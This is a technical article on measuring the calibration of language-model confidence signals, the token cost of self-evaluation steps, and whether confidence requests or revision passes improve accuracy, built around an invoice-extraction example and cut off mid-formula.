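# Self-evaluation and stated confidence in language model pipelines: what they cost and whether they improve reliability

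## What self-evaluation and stated confidence are, and how they are judged

Self-evaluation is any step in which a language model judges its own answer, whether by a score, a true/false verdict or a written critique. The simplest form is stated confidence, in which the model gives a number or phrase with its answer to indicate how likely the answer is to be correct. Research papers usually call this verbalised confidence. Developers add these steps to pipelines because a language model's wrong answers generally look like its right ones. A pipeline is software that passes a model's output directly to a database, a payment system or another model. Each added step uses more tokens, which are the word fragments that models read and write and that providers bill for. The natural baseline for comparison is a plain prompt, a single request for an answer that doesn't mention confidence or checking.

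Reading figures off business documents is a typical use. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026), a study of invoice extraction, argues that a silently wrong value does more damage there than a visibly missing one. The expected damage therefore depends on more than accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that two models that are both right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one gives its errors low confidence scores, because those scores help people find the errors.

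### One invoice, five requests

For example, an invoice might show a total of 1,500.00, a deposit of 300.00 already paid and a balance of 1,200.00, and the pipeline has to find the amount due. The right answer is 1,200.00, and the most likely mistake is 1,500.00, because that figure appears next to the word "total".

The plain prompt reads: "Give the amount due on this invoice. Reply with the figure only." Suppose the reply is 1,200.00. Where the provider exposes the model's output distribution, this reply already comes with a signal, the probability the model assigned to each token given the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole string. Long strings get small products, so researchers often take the T-th root of the product for an answer of T tokens, or average the token probabilities. Either way, the number measures how likely the model was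 to produce that particular string, and the same claim can be written as several strings. "1,200.00", "1200" and "£1,200" make the same claim but split the probability between them, so a low value may reflect doubt about the format rather than the amount.

A prompt can ask for stated confidence by adding a field to the reply, as in "Give the amount due, and the probability from 0 to 1 that it is correct." The model might then return 1,200.00 and 0.9. The prompt can also ask for the number in a second turn, or in a fresh conversation that presents the answer as a proposal to assess. The wording matters a good deal. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested five small open models with three confidence formats: an integer from 0 to 100, one of five labels, and a choice between answering and passing with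 a penalty for errors. The rank correlations between the formats ran from −0.07 to 0.25. Stated confidence therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and a result for one wording may not carry over to another.

To measure P(True), the pipeline makes a follow-up call containing the invoice, the proposed amount, and the question of whether the proposal is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to "(A)", whichever letter it prints. Reading it requires access to token probabilities. Without that access, a pipeline can repeat the question several times and count the "true" verdicts, but the extra calls add to the cost.

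A revision pass is also a second call, but it returns an answer. The prompt might be "Check this amount against the invoice and return the correct amount." The pass may correct a wrong amount or replace a correct one with a wrong one. Unless the prompt also asks for a score, the only sign of doubt is whether the amount changed.

Repeated sampling sends the plain prompt several times with some randomness in the choice of tokens. The agreement score, which papers call self-consistency, is the share of samples that give the same answer. If four of five runs return 1,200.00 and one returns 1,500.00, the score for 1,200.00 is 0.8, provided the pipeline first converts the figures to a common format. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of financial documents, explains that the main weakness of this score is that resampling exposes only errors that vary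 from run to run. A model that mistakenly reads the "total" line every time will return 1,500.00 in all five runs, with an agreement score of 1.0.

*The Origins of Stochasticity*, a survey by Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), sorts these signals by whether they need one generation or several, and by whether they need the model's internals or only its text. Anyone building a pipeline faces the same two questions. Stated confidence needs only the text of one generation, which explains much of its appeal. P(True) needs token probabilities, and agreement needs several generations.

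### Origins

The mismatch between strings and claims motivated early work on stated confidence. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to write a confidence after each answer. The model was trained on about 10,000 addition and subtraction answers, labelled with GPT-3's actual success rate on problems of that type, and then tested on other arithmetic. The answers stayed fixed, so only the confidence scores could improve. On questions with several valid answers, the scores had a mean squared error of 22.0%, against 34.1% for a baseline that gave every answer the same score. But on multiplication and division, the baseline had a lower calibration error, at 8.5% against 19.0%.

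*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gave P(True) its name and usual form, though Lin and colleagues had already studied a similar measure. In Anthropic's tests of models with up to 52 billion parameters, answers with a P(True) above 50% were right far more often than answers in general. Without worked examples in the prompt, the scores were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and did much less to separate right samples from wrong ones.

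By 2023 the most widely used models were chat systems trained on human feedback, and few of their providers exposed token probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) prompted such models to state their confidence as a number or a phrase, either in the same reply as the answer or in a second turn. On factual questions the stated figures were typically better calibrated than probabilities estimated from ten samples, often with half the error. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reported less encouraging results from a wider set of prompts on five models. Most stated scores fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. The paper also scored calibration and failure prediction separately, and the models were noticeably worse at predicting failures.

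### Accuracy, calibration and ranking

An extra step might improve accuracy, calibration or ranking. Accuracy is the share of amounts that are right. Calibration is how closely the confidence scores match accuracy, so about 80% of the amounts given 80% confidence should be right. Ranking is how consistently right amounts get higher confidence scores than wrong ones. A pipeline can improve on any one of these without improving on the others.

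A confidence score can improve accuracy only if the pipeline acts on it. If the model wrongly extracts 1,500.00 and reports a confidence of 0.3, the figure still goes into the database unless a rule stops it. A revision pass or a majority vote over samples can change the figure itself, for better or worse, but may not produce a usable score.

A change in accuracy can also change measured calibration, even if the confidence scores stay the same. When Xiong and colleagues asked models to reason step by step, accuracy rose considerably on some tasks while stated confidence stayed between 80% and 100%. The gap between accuracy and confidence shrank, so measured calibration improved, though the models had not necessarily become any better at judging their answers.

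A confidence score's calibration can change without affecting its ranking, which depends only on the order of the scores. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that any rescaling that preserves this order leaves the ranking unchanged. In Kumar's invoice study, a rescaling fitted on separate data cut the calibration error of a trained confidence score from 0.199 to 0.034, while its measure of ranking barely changed, from 0.928 to 0.926. Poor calibration is therefore easier to fix than poor ranking, given some labelled answers, because order-preserving rescaling cannot improve the ranking.

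### Ten answers and four measures

The standard measures need only a score for each answer and a label for whether the answer was right. Suppose a model extracts the amount due from ten invoices and gets nine right. The table gives three invented sets of scores for these ten answers, along with the results calculated in the next paragraphs.

| | Every answer 95% | Spread scores | Spread scores, rescaled |
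|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices 1–4 (right) | 95% | 90% | 100% |
| Invoices 5–7 (right) | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| Invoice 8 (right) | 95% | 60% | 100% |
| Invoice 9 (right) | 95% | 40% | 50% |
| Invoice 10 (wrong) | 95% | 40% | 50% |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0925 | 0.084 | 0.05 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

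Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar scores. Each group counts in proportion to its size:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

When every answer gets 95%, there is a single group with accuracy 0.90 and confidence 0.95, so the ECE is 0.05, which most readers would accept. The spread scores form four groups. The four answers at 90% were all right, so the gap is 0.1 and the weight 0.4, which contributes 0.04. The group at 80% contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and the single answer at 60% contributes 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. One of the two answers at 40% was right, so the gap is 0.1 and the contribution 0.02. The total is 0.16, about three times the ECE of the constant score. A constant score of 90%, which matches the overall accuracy, would have an ECE of exactly zero.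 *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also describes this problem.

The third column replaces each spread score with the accuracy of its group. This makes ECE zero by construction, because the correction is fitted and tested on the same ten answers. A real pipeline has to fit the correction on one set of labelled answers and test it on another.

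ECE figures from different papers are hard to compare because researchers choose how to group the answers. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each of ten groups, while Ghosh and colleagues cut the confidence scale into equal intervals. Moving from fifteen intervals to ten lowered the ECE of one of Ghosh and colleagues' signals from 0.050 to 0.034. The formula can also differ, as Tian and colleagues square the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

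The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. At a constant 95%, each of the nine right answers adds 0.05² = 0.0025 and the wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025, for a total of 0.925 and a mean of 0.0925. For the spread scores, the ten squared differences total 0.84, for a mean of 0.084. The spread scores therefore do better than the constant on the Brier score, although they did worse on ECE.

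The reason for the reversal becomes visible when the Brier score is split into three parts, a method borrowed from weather forecasting:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures calibration error as the weighted mean of the squared gaps. Resolution measures how far the accuracy of the groups departs from the overall accuracy, and it is large when the scores sort the answers well. Uncertainty depends only on the share of answers that are right, so it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for all three columns. The constant has a reliability term of 0.0025 and a resolution of zero. The spread scores have a reliability term of 0.034 and a resolution of 0.040, so their better sorting outweighs their worse calibration. Rescaling them reduces the reliability term to zero and leaves the resolution at 0.040.

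Ghosh and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, on 842 questions with both signals. Stated confidence had a better ECE than agreement among ten samples (0.037 against 0.070), but half the resolution and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). Like forecasts of average weather every day, the stated scores clustered near the overall accuracy. They had already gone through a calibration step.

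AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) defines it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Nine right answers and one wrong answer make nine pairs. At a constant 95%, all nine pairs are ties, so AUROC is 4.5 ÷ 9 = 0.5 and the scores don't help find invoice 10. With the spread scores, eight right answers score higher than the wrong one and invoice 9 ties with it, so AUROC is 8.5 ÷ 9, or 0.94.

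Real models can produce scores like those in the constant column. In one experiment by Xiong and colleagues, GPT-4 reasoned step by step through GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its accuracy was 93.6%, so its ECE was a low 0.064, but the identical scores could not be used to find the mistakes. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) reports a similar result for a small model that named dishes in photographs. On clean images, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.49, against 0.92 for token probability on the same answers, although their calibration charts looked alike. That comparison rests on a single error in a hundred images. The comparison on heavily blurred copies is more reliable because the model made eight errors, and the AUROCs were 0.50 for stated confidence and 0.95 for token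 probability.

Small counts like these are a common problem with AUROC. In the ten-invoice example, AUROC depends entirely on the score of one wrong answer. If a revision pass corrected invoice 10, accuracy would reach 100% and AUROC would be undefined, because there would be no wrong answer left to compare. AUROC also doesn't measure whether a score matches the chance that an answer is right. A team that wants to accept any amount with at least a 95% chance of being right needs calibrated scores, even if the ranking is perfect.

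The risk-coverage curve comes closest to the decision a pipeline has to make. Coverage is the share of outputs that the pipeline accepts without further checking at a given threshold. Risk, or selective risk, is the error rate among those accepted outputs. The curve shows how risk changes with coverage as the threshold falls. With the spread scores, the pipeline accepts seven invoices at a threshold of 80% and eight at 60%, with no errors in either case. At 40% it accepts all ten, and the risk is 10%. With the constant score, the pipeline can only accept everything or nothing. Picking invoices at random would give an expected risk of 10% at any coverage.

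The area under this curve summarizes it as one number, the average risk over the ten possible levels of coverage. With ties broken at random, it is about 0.016 for the spread scores and 0.10 for the constant. The "AUC" in the tables of Tian and colleagues is the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage, not AUROC, and higher is better. Both areas, unlike AUROC, also depend on the model's overall accuracy, so a more accurate extractor will usually score better even if its confidence is no more informative.

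For a live system, one point on the curve often matters more than the area. Jin and colleagues set a limit on selective risk, then use held-out documents to choose a threshold that stays within it. The threshold determines coverage, the share of fields that need no human review. Residual error is the share of all outputs still wrong after checking or review, so it differs from selective risk, which counts only accepted outputs. If a pipeline accepts half its outputs at a selective risk of 4%, and reviewers correct every mistake in the other half, the residual error is 2%.

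## What the extra step costs compared with a plain prompt

Providers charge more for the tokens a model writes than for the tokens it reads. The cost of processing one item is a sum over all the calls it takes:

cost = sum over calls of (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Input means everything the pipeline sends, so when a second call includes the same invoice, the provider charges for the invoice's text again. Output includes the hidden reasoning that many current models write before their visible reply. OpenAI's usage records count these reasoning tokens as output. The formula covers only the provider's bill, not the wages of anyone who reviews the results.

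In early December 2026, output cost five times as much as input on the main models of two large providers. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 and $0.50. OpenAI's *Flagship models* page lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40, and GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a rate card from August, shows the same ratio for every model on it. However, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, prompts of more than 272,000 tokens are charged at double the usual input price but only 1.5 times the usual output price, which lowers the ratio to 3.75.

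### The invoice example in units

An output token costs five times as much as an input token on each model, so we can compare the cost of steps without choosing a model. Let one unit be the price of one input token. Suppose the pipeline now extracts several fields from each invoice, using 1,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens. The plain call costs 1,000 + 300 × 5 = 2,500 units, which is one cent on Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth of a cent on Haiku 5.5.

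A confidence field might need 40 more input tokens for the instruction and 15 more output tokens for the score. This raises the cost by 40 + (15 × 5) = 115 units, or about 5%.

Asking for the score in a follow-up question requires a second call. That call has to include the 1,000-token prompt, the 300-token answer, and about 60 tokens for the question. With a ten-token reply, it costs 1,360 + 50 = 1,410 units, or 56% of the cost of the plain call. Nearly all of that is for text the model has already processed. If the provider has cached that text and charges a tenth of the normal price for it, the cost falls to 130 + 60 + 50 = 240 units, or about 10% of the cost of the plain call.

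A revision pass has the same 1,360 input tokens but produces much more output. If the check and the new answer take 450 tokens, the pass costs 1,360 + 2,250 = 3,610 units, which adds 144% to the cost of the plain call. Caching would reduce the increase only to 98%, because most of the cost is output. A second sample repeats the plain call and adds 100%.

| Extra step | Extra calls | Added units | Added cost | Added cost with 3,000 reasoning tokens in every call |
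|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence field | 0 | 115 | 5% | 0.7% |
| Follow-up question | 1 | 1,410 | 56% | 94% |
| Follow-up question, earlier text cached | 1 | 240 | 10% | 87% |
| Revision pass | 1 | 3,610 | 144% | 106% |
| Second sample | 1 | 2,500 | 100% | 100% |

Counting calls is therefore a poor way to estimate cost. Every step in the table except the confidence field adds one call, yet without reasoning the added cost ranges from 10% to 144%. The confidence field adds no calls, but it can still add a lot to the cost. If the pipeline requires a separate score for each of 20 extracted values, at 15 tokens per score, the scores double the length of the reply and add 62% to the cost.

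The percentages also depend on the length of the document. With a 10,000-token contract and the same 300-token reply, the confidence field adds 1%, while an uncached follow-up adds 91%. The added cost in dollars depends on the model. For a million invoices, the revision pass adds about $14,400 on Claude Opus 5.5 and about $360 on Haiku 5.5.

### Hidden reasoning

The last column of the table is for a model that writes 3,000 reasoning tokens before each reply. The plain call then costs 1,000 + 3,300 × 5 = 17,500 units. The confidence field still adds 115 units, less than 1% of that. A second sample still doubles the cost because it repeats both the reasoning and the answer.

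The cost of a follow-up depends on whether the model reasons again. If it replies immediately with a number, and the pipeline doesn't send the earlier reasoning back, the follow-up costs 1,410 units, or 8% of the cost of the plain call. If it reasons for another 3,000 tokens, the follow-up costs 16,410 units, or 94%. With 1,000 reasoning tokens, it costs 37%. Caching makes little difference here because it only reduces the price of input.

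Turning down the reasoning for the follow-up saves far more than caching, though the two can conflict. According to OpenAI's caching guide, changing a request's reasoning setting can alter hidden instructions at the start of the prompt, and everything after them then loses the caching discount. On GPT-6 models, developers can avoid this by appending the new setting to the conversation. In the example, losing the discount costs 1,170 units, while avoiding the second round of reasoning saves 15,000.

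A confidence field can also add cost indirectly, by making the model reason longer. If asking for a score lengthens the reasoning by 10%, the extra 300 tokens cost 1,500 units, thirteen times as much as the field itself. Prompts that tell the model to check its work before giving a score may well lengthen the reasoning this way. A team can detect the increase only by comparing output-token counts with and without the field.

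### Caching and batch discounts

The 10% figure for a cached follow-up is close to a best case. With prompt caching, the provider stores its intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and charges less when a later call begins with the same text. The discount can be larger than in the example. Repeated text costs 5% of the normal input price on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and 2.5% on Claude Fable 5.2. But the calculation omits several charges and conditions.

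Storing the text costs 1.25 times the input price for the shortest storage period, which is five minutes at Anthropic and 30 minutes at OpenAI. For the 1,000-token prompt, that adds 250 units to the first call. The pipeline also pays the full input price to send the first answer back, because OpenAI's automatic caching stores a conversation only up to the latest message from the user or a tool. The follow-up then costs 100 units for the prompt, 300 for the answer, 60 for the question and 50 for the reply. With the storage charge, the total is 760 units, or about 30% of the plain call. Automatic caching would also store the new text in the second call, adding another 90 units, unless the developer marks where storage should stop.

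Short prompts may not qualify for caching. OpenAI's minimum is 1,024 tokens on its current models, so the 1,000-token prompt would be too short and the follow-up would cost the full 56%. AWS's *Prompt caching for faster model inference* gives a minimum of 512 tokens for current Claude models on Amazon's cloud platform, where the same prompt would qualify.

The order of the text also matters, because the discount applies only to an unchanged beginning. If a P(True) call opens with new instructions for a checker and then repeats the invoice, the call is billed at full price, because nothing after the first changed word matches the stored text. The discount still applies if the invoice and the original instructions come first and the new question comes last.

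Many pipelines also reuse the same long instructions for every document. OpenAI calculates that the shared beginning of ten calls costs a total of 2.15 times its normal price, instead of ten times. This discount also applies to the plain prompt, so a team should compare the extra step with the plain prompt's discounted price, not its list price.

Very long documents can make a follow-up expensive. Anthropic charges five times as much for Haiku 5.5 calls when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, and cached text counts towards that limit. A plain prompt of 99,900 tokens is below the limit, but the follow-up adds the first answer and a question, which push it over. Without caching, the follow-up then costs about five times as much as the plain call.

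Both providers halve their input and output prices for batch jobs, which don't need an immediate reply. OpenAI also takes 30% off eligible background requests that can wait up to two hours, and 40% off those that can wait up to eight. If a pipeline sends both the answer and the check in batches, the percentages in the table stay the same. If it answers immediately and checks later in a batch, an uncached follow-up adds 28% instead of 56%. Anthropic lets users combine batch and caching discounts, but the cached text may expire before the later batch runs.

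### Delay, failed replies and retries

A more expensive step can add less time than a cheaper one. A follow-up or revision pass can't start until the first answer exists, so its time adds to the total, but extra samples can run in parallel. Suppose a model takes one second to start replying and then writes 100 tokens a second. The plain call takes 4 seconds. The confidence field adds 0.15 seconds, the follow-up 1.1 and the revision pass 5.5. A second sample doubles the cost but adds almost no time if it runs alongside the first, although the pipeline has to wait for the slower of the two. With 3,000 reasoning tokens, the plain call takes 34 seconds, and a follow-up with as much reasoning adds another 31.

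Running samples in parallel can lose a caching discount, because a call can reuse only text that an earlier call has stored. If the pipeline ran the two samples one after the other and the prompt qualified for caching at a tenth of the usual price, the second sample and the storage charge would together add 74% to the cost instead of 100%.

Caching also shortens the wait before a reply starts, mainly for long prompts. Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude* gives figures from the time of Claude 3.5, several generations ago. Caching cut the time to the first token from 11.5 to 2.4 seconds for a 100,000-token prompt, but only from 1.6 to 1.1 seconds for a 10,000-token prompt. Some models also have a fast mode, and Anthropic's doubles the price for up to 2.5 times the output speed. Rate limits can also restrict throughput. OpenAI limits the requests and tokens that an account can send per minute,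 so a pipeline already at its request limit would process half as many invoices if each one needed a second call.

Some replies are unusable because the model leaves out the score, writes "fairly sure" instead of a number, or breaks the required format. The provider still bills for them. If a share f of replies fails and the pipeline retries until one succeeds, each item needs 1 ÷ (1 − f) calls on average. If adding a confidence field raises the failure rate from zero to 2%, the cost of the field rises from 4.6% to 6.7% of the plain call, because each retry repeats the whole extraction. With 3,000 reasoning tokens, it rises from 0.7% to 2.7%. When a separate follow-up fails, the pipeline only has to repeat the follow-up. It can also skip the retry and treat a missing score as low confidence.

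OpenAI and other providers offer structured outputs, a feature that holds replies to a set format and should make formatting failures rarer. Research results can understate how often these failures occur. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) discarded badly formatted replies and lost fewer than 1% of their questions, but they made ten attempts at each question and dropped it only if all ten failed. A pipeline that makes one attempt could lose more.

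### How studies count the cost

*Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives an early estimate that self-evaluation increases inference time by one or two times. The method, tested mainly on Google's PaLM-2, first samples four answers to each question. In the simpler versions, the model either picks the best answer from a multiple-choice list or judges whether a proposed answer is right, much as in P(True). In a hybrid version, it picks an answer from the list and then judges it. The estimate matches the number of evaluation stages and leaves out the time needed to generate the additional samples.

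The hybrid needs six calls (four samples, one selection and one judgement), while a plain prompt needs one. At the lengths and prices of the invoice example, the samples cost 10,000 units, the selection 2,265 and the judgement 1,365. The total is 13,630 units, about 5.5 times the cost of the plain call. Only about a quarter of that is for self-evaluation, because each evaluation reply is a single letter. Ren and colleagues also tried averaging the selection over every possible order of the answers (24 orders for four answers), since models can favour certain positions in a list. The averaging changed the results little, and they left it out of their main tests because of the expense.

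The number of calls can also grow with the length of the answer. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim-by-claim method in which a response with four claims takes six calls if each claim gets its own check.

Del and colleagues mostly measured cost in samples. Each sample was a complete reasoning trace with its answer, and could run to 60,000 tokens. This is a reasonable unit for reasoning models because reasoning accounts for most of the cost and every sample repeats it. The study also tested a judge, a separate pass that reads the whole trace and gives it a confidence score, and that could use up to another 60,000 tokens. Del and colleagues considered the judge worse value than drawing a second sample and combining the two samples' agreement with their stated confidence.

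In the invoice example, a judge can cost more than a second sample. If the first answer used 3,000 reasoning tokens and the judge reads that trace, its input is 4,360 tokens. If it then reasons for another 3,000 tokens before giving its score, it adds 19,410 units, or 111% of the cost of the plain call. A second sample adds 100%, and a judge that scores without reasoning would add only 25%.

The cost of a score also depends on whether the pipeline needs the answer anyway. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a confidence score before they attempted a question and again after they had answered it. The cost comparison includes the answer in the cost of the later score, which is right for a system that uses the score to decide what to do before answering, such as whether to look up documents. In the invoice example, the early score costs 1,000 + 60 + 50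 = 1,110 units. The later one costs 2,500 for the answer plus 1,410 for the score, a total of 3,910 units, or about 3.5 times as much.

Kale notes that if the pipeline has to produce the answer anyway, the later score adds only the cost of the extra query. That is 1,410 units in the example, or 27% more than the early score. Reasoning widens the gap between including the answer's cost and leaving it out. With 3,000 reasoning tokens for the answer and none for the scores, the later score costs 17 times as much as the early one if the answer is included, but still only 27% more if it isn't.

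Kale estimated costs from average text lengths and the providers' prices in May 2026. Replies could not exceed 450 tokens, so the estimates don't apply to models that write thousands of reasoning tokens. The more expensive score was not always better. On logic puzzles, the later score had a lower ECE than the early one for GPT-5.4 (0.286 against 0.483) but a higher one for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.472 against 0.341).

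An invoice pipeline has to extract the values anyway, so scoring them later adds only the cost of the extra query. Token probabilities, where available, come with output the pipeline already generates, so they use no extra tokens. An agreement score also uses no extra tokens if the pipeline already takes a majority vote over several samples.

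## Whether asking for confidence or a check makes answers more accurate

A confidence field or a revision pass adds to the cost and might also change the answers. The only purpose of a revision pass is to improve the answers, while any change from a confidence field would be a side effect.

### The confidence request alone

*DARMOK* (Chatterjee, 2026) directly tested whether asking two recent models for a confidence score changed their answers. This mattered because Darmok, a system for solving British cryptic crosswords, ignores answers whose stated confidence is too low.

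Chatterjee tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 on 463 clues with three versions of the prompt, for 2,778 calls in total. The full version asked for an explanation of the wordplay, a draft answer, a confidence score with a reason, and a final answer. Another version left out the score and the draft, and the shortest asked only for the answer. On clues where both calls finished in time, leaving out the score and the draft made no difference to Gemini's accuracy and lowered Claude's by 0.55 points. Chatterjee also made a comparison with an earlier run that differed only in whether the prompt asked for a score. Accuracy was about 0.3 points lower without the score on both models.

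Differences of this size are within the noise. Without the score and draft, Claude lost seven right answers and gained five, and about 3% of its answers changed when Chatterjee sent the same prompt twice. The experiment can rule out a large effect, but not one of a point or two. These figures exclude calls that timed out. If those calls are counted as wrong, accuracy without the score is 1.9 points higher on Gemini and 1.3 points higher on Claude, which is still within the noise.

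Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, found no effect on accuracy either. They tested 30 open models on eight classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The models replied with an option and a confidence score from 0 to 10. On an accuracy scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, models trained to follow instructions averaged 0.367 with the confidence request and 0.370 without it. Base models, which lack that training, averaged 0.405 or 0.413 with the request, depending on the prompt, and 0.405 without it. Averaging over the eight tasks could hide a gain on one task that cancels a loss on another.

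Asking for a confidence score slightly lowered the average probability that the base models gave their chosen option, from 0.617 to 0.569 or 0.596. A pipeline that filters a base model's answers by token probability may therefore need a new threshold after adding a confidence field. Accuracy also changed when Zhang and colleagues varied the confidence scores in a prompt's worked examples, so prompts that include such examples need some care.

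### Field order and output format

Adding a score usually means asking for a structured reply with several fields, and the order or format of those fields could affect the answer. In Chatterjee's tests, putting the answer before the explanation changed accuracy by only −0.7 points on Gemini and +0.3 on Claude. Both models reason at length before writing the visible reply, and Chatterjee suggests that most of the search for an answer happens during that reasoning. The result may not hold for a model without hidden reasoning, which would have to write its answer before any of its working.

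Removing the explanation did lower accuracy. When the prompt asked only for an answer and a score, Gemini finished more clues within the time limit, but its accuracy on those it answered fell from 98.5% to 90.1%. Part of the fall came from hard clues that Gemini hadn't finished in time with the full prompt. But on the clues it finished with both prompts, removing the explanation also lost nine answers that had been right and confident enough to use, and gained none. A team that cuts an explanation to make room for a confidence field could therefore lose accuracy and wrongly blame the confidence field.

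Formatting errors can also look like reasoning errors. When Chatterjee removed three fields from the start of the JSON reply, Claude's accuracy appeared to fall by 4.75 points because the strict parser rejected 30 replies with syntax errors. The errors were around the confidence field, which held the score and the reason inside its own pair of braces. A more tolerant parser recovered all 30 replies, 29 of which were correct, and the apparent loss disappeared.

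Smaller models can have much more trouble with structured replies. *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (Prajapati and Mohite, 2026) tested a pipeline of five roles on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model small enough for a personal computer. The pipeline solved 45% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems when the roles passed their results along as JSON, and 82% when they used plain text. The model produced malformed JSON 30–40% of the time, and the fragments disrupted later roles. The plain-text version also had rewritten prompts, and the JSON figure comes from 200 problems instead of 500, so the comparison is imperfect. But the 37-point gap is far larger than any effect of the confidence request itself.

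### When a revision pass pays

Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, f the share of wrong answers that a revision pass fixes, and b the share of right answers that it breaks. Wrong answers make up 1 − a of the total, so the pass fixes (1 − a)f of all answers and breaks ab of them:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)f − ab

The pass improves accuracy only if f ÷ b is greater than a ÷ (1 − a). That threshold rises steeply as the first answers get more accurate, because there are fewer errors to fix and more right answers to break.

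| Accuracy before the pass | f must be more than | Highest b that a pass with f = 20% can afford |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 × b | 20% |
| 75% | 3 × b | 6.7% |
| 90% | 9 × b | 2.2% |
| 95% | 19 × b | 1.1% |
| 99% | 99 × b | 0.2% |

For example, suppose a pipeline gets the amount due right on 950 of 1,000 invoices, and a revision pass fixes 20% of the wrong amounts but breaks 1% of the right ones. On average it fixes 10 invoices and breaks 9.5, for a gain of half an invoice. At the earlier estimate of 3,610 units per pass, checking all 1,000 invoices on Claude Opus 5.5 costs $14.44, or about $29 for each additional right answer. A small change in the break rate makes a large difference. If the pass broke only 0.2% of the right amounts, the gain would be 8.1 invoices, at about $1.80 each.

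Repeating the pass can also lower accuracy. If each pass corrected the same share f of wrong answers and broke the same share b of right ones, accuracy would move towards f ÷ (f + b), whatever the starting point. With f at 20% and b at 1%, that limit is 95.2%, so repeated passes would improve a pipeline that starts at 90% and worsen one that starts at 97%. In practice, f is likely to fall with each pass because the remaining errors are the harder ones.

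### A pass that broke 51 programs

Prajapati and Mohite also tested a revision pass on the same 7B model. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, the first call solved 156. The second call fixed 4 of the 8 wrong programs (f = 50%) but broke 51 of the 156 working ones (b = 33%). At that starting accuracy, f had to be at least 19.5 times b to keep accuracy from falling, and it was only 1.5 times b. Accuracy fell from 95.1% to 66.5%, while token use rose to 2.7 times that of the plain prompt.

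The wording of the second prompt caused most of the damage. It included an instruction to always present the final function in a code block, which led the model to rewrite programs that already worked. A milder prompt without that instruction fixed two programs and broke none, raising accuracy to 96.3%. The plain prompt had reached the same score in a single call, so the milder second pass only made up for a slightly worse first prompt.

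On GSM8K, the two-call method scored 86.2% and the plain prompt scored 75.0%, but most of that gain came before the checking step. The first call, which used a different prompt from the plain one, had already reached 85.4%. The second call fixed 5 of 73 wrong answers and broke 1 of 427 right ones, adding 0.8 points. If the second call were equally likely to fix or break an answer, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. To measure what a revision pass adds, a study has to compare the final answers with the first answers from the same run, as well as with the plain prompt's answers.

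Prajapati and Mohite recommend a revision pass when the plain prompt scores below 85% and advise against it above 90%. Those cut-offs come from one small model and two benchmarks. The formula also shows why no single cut-off suits every pipeline. The milder prompt helped slightly at 95% accuracy because it didn't make any right answers wrong. A prompt that made a third of the right answers wrong would do harm even at 75% unless it corrected almost all the wrong ones.

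### Why models miss their own errors

The low fix rate on GSM8K is typical of a wider difficulty. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models fail to correct errors because they lack the knowledge or because they don't use it. The test presents the same error in two places. In one condition the wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3, is part of the user's message. In the other it is the beginning of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. Tsui compares how often the model reaches the right answer in each case:

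blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

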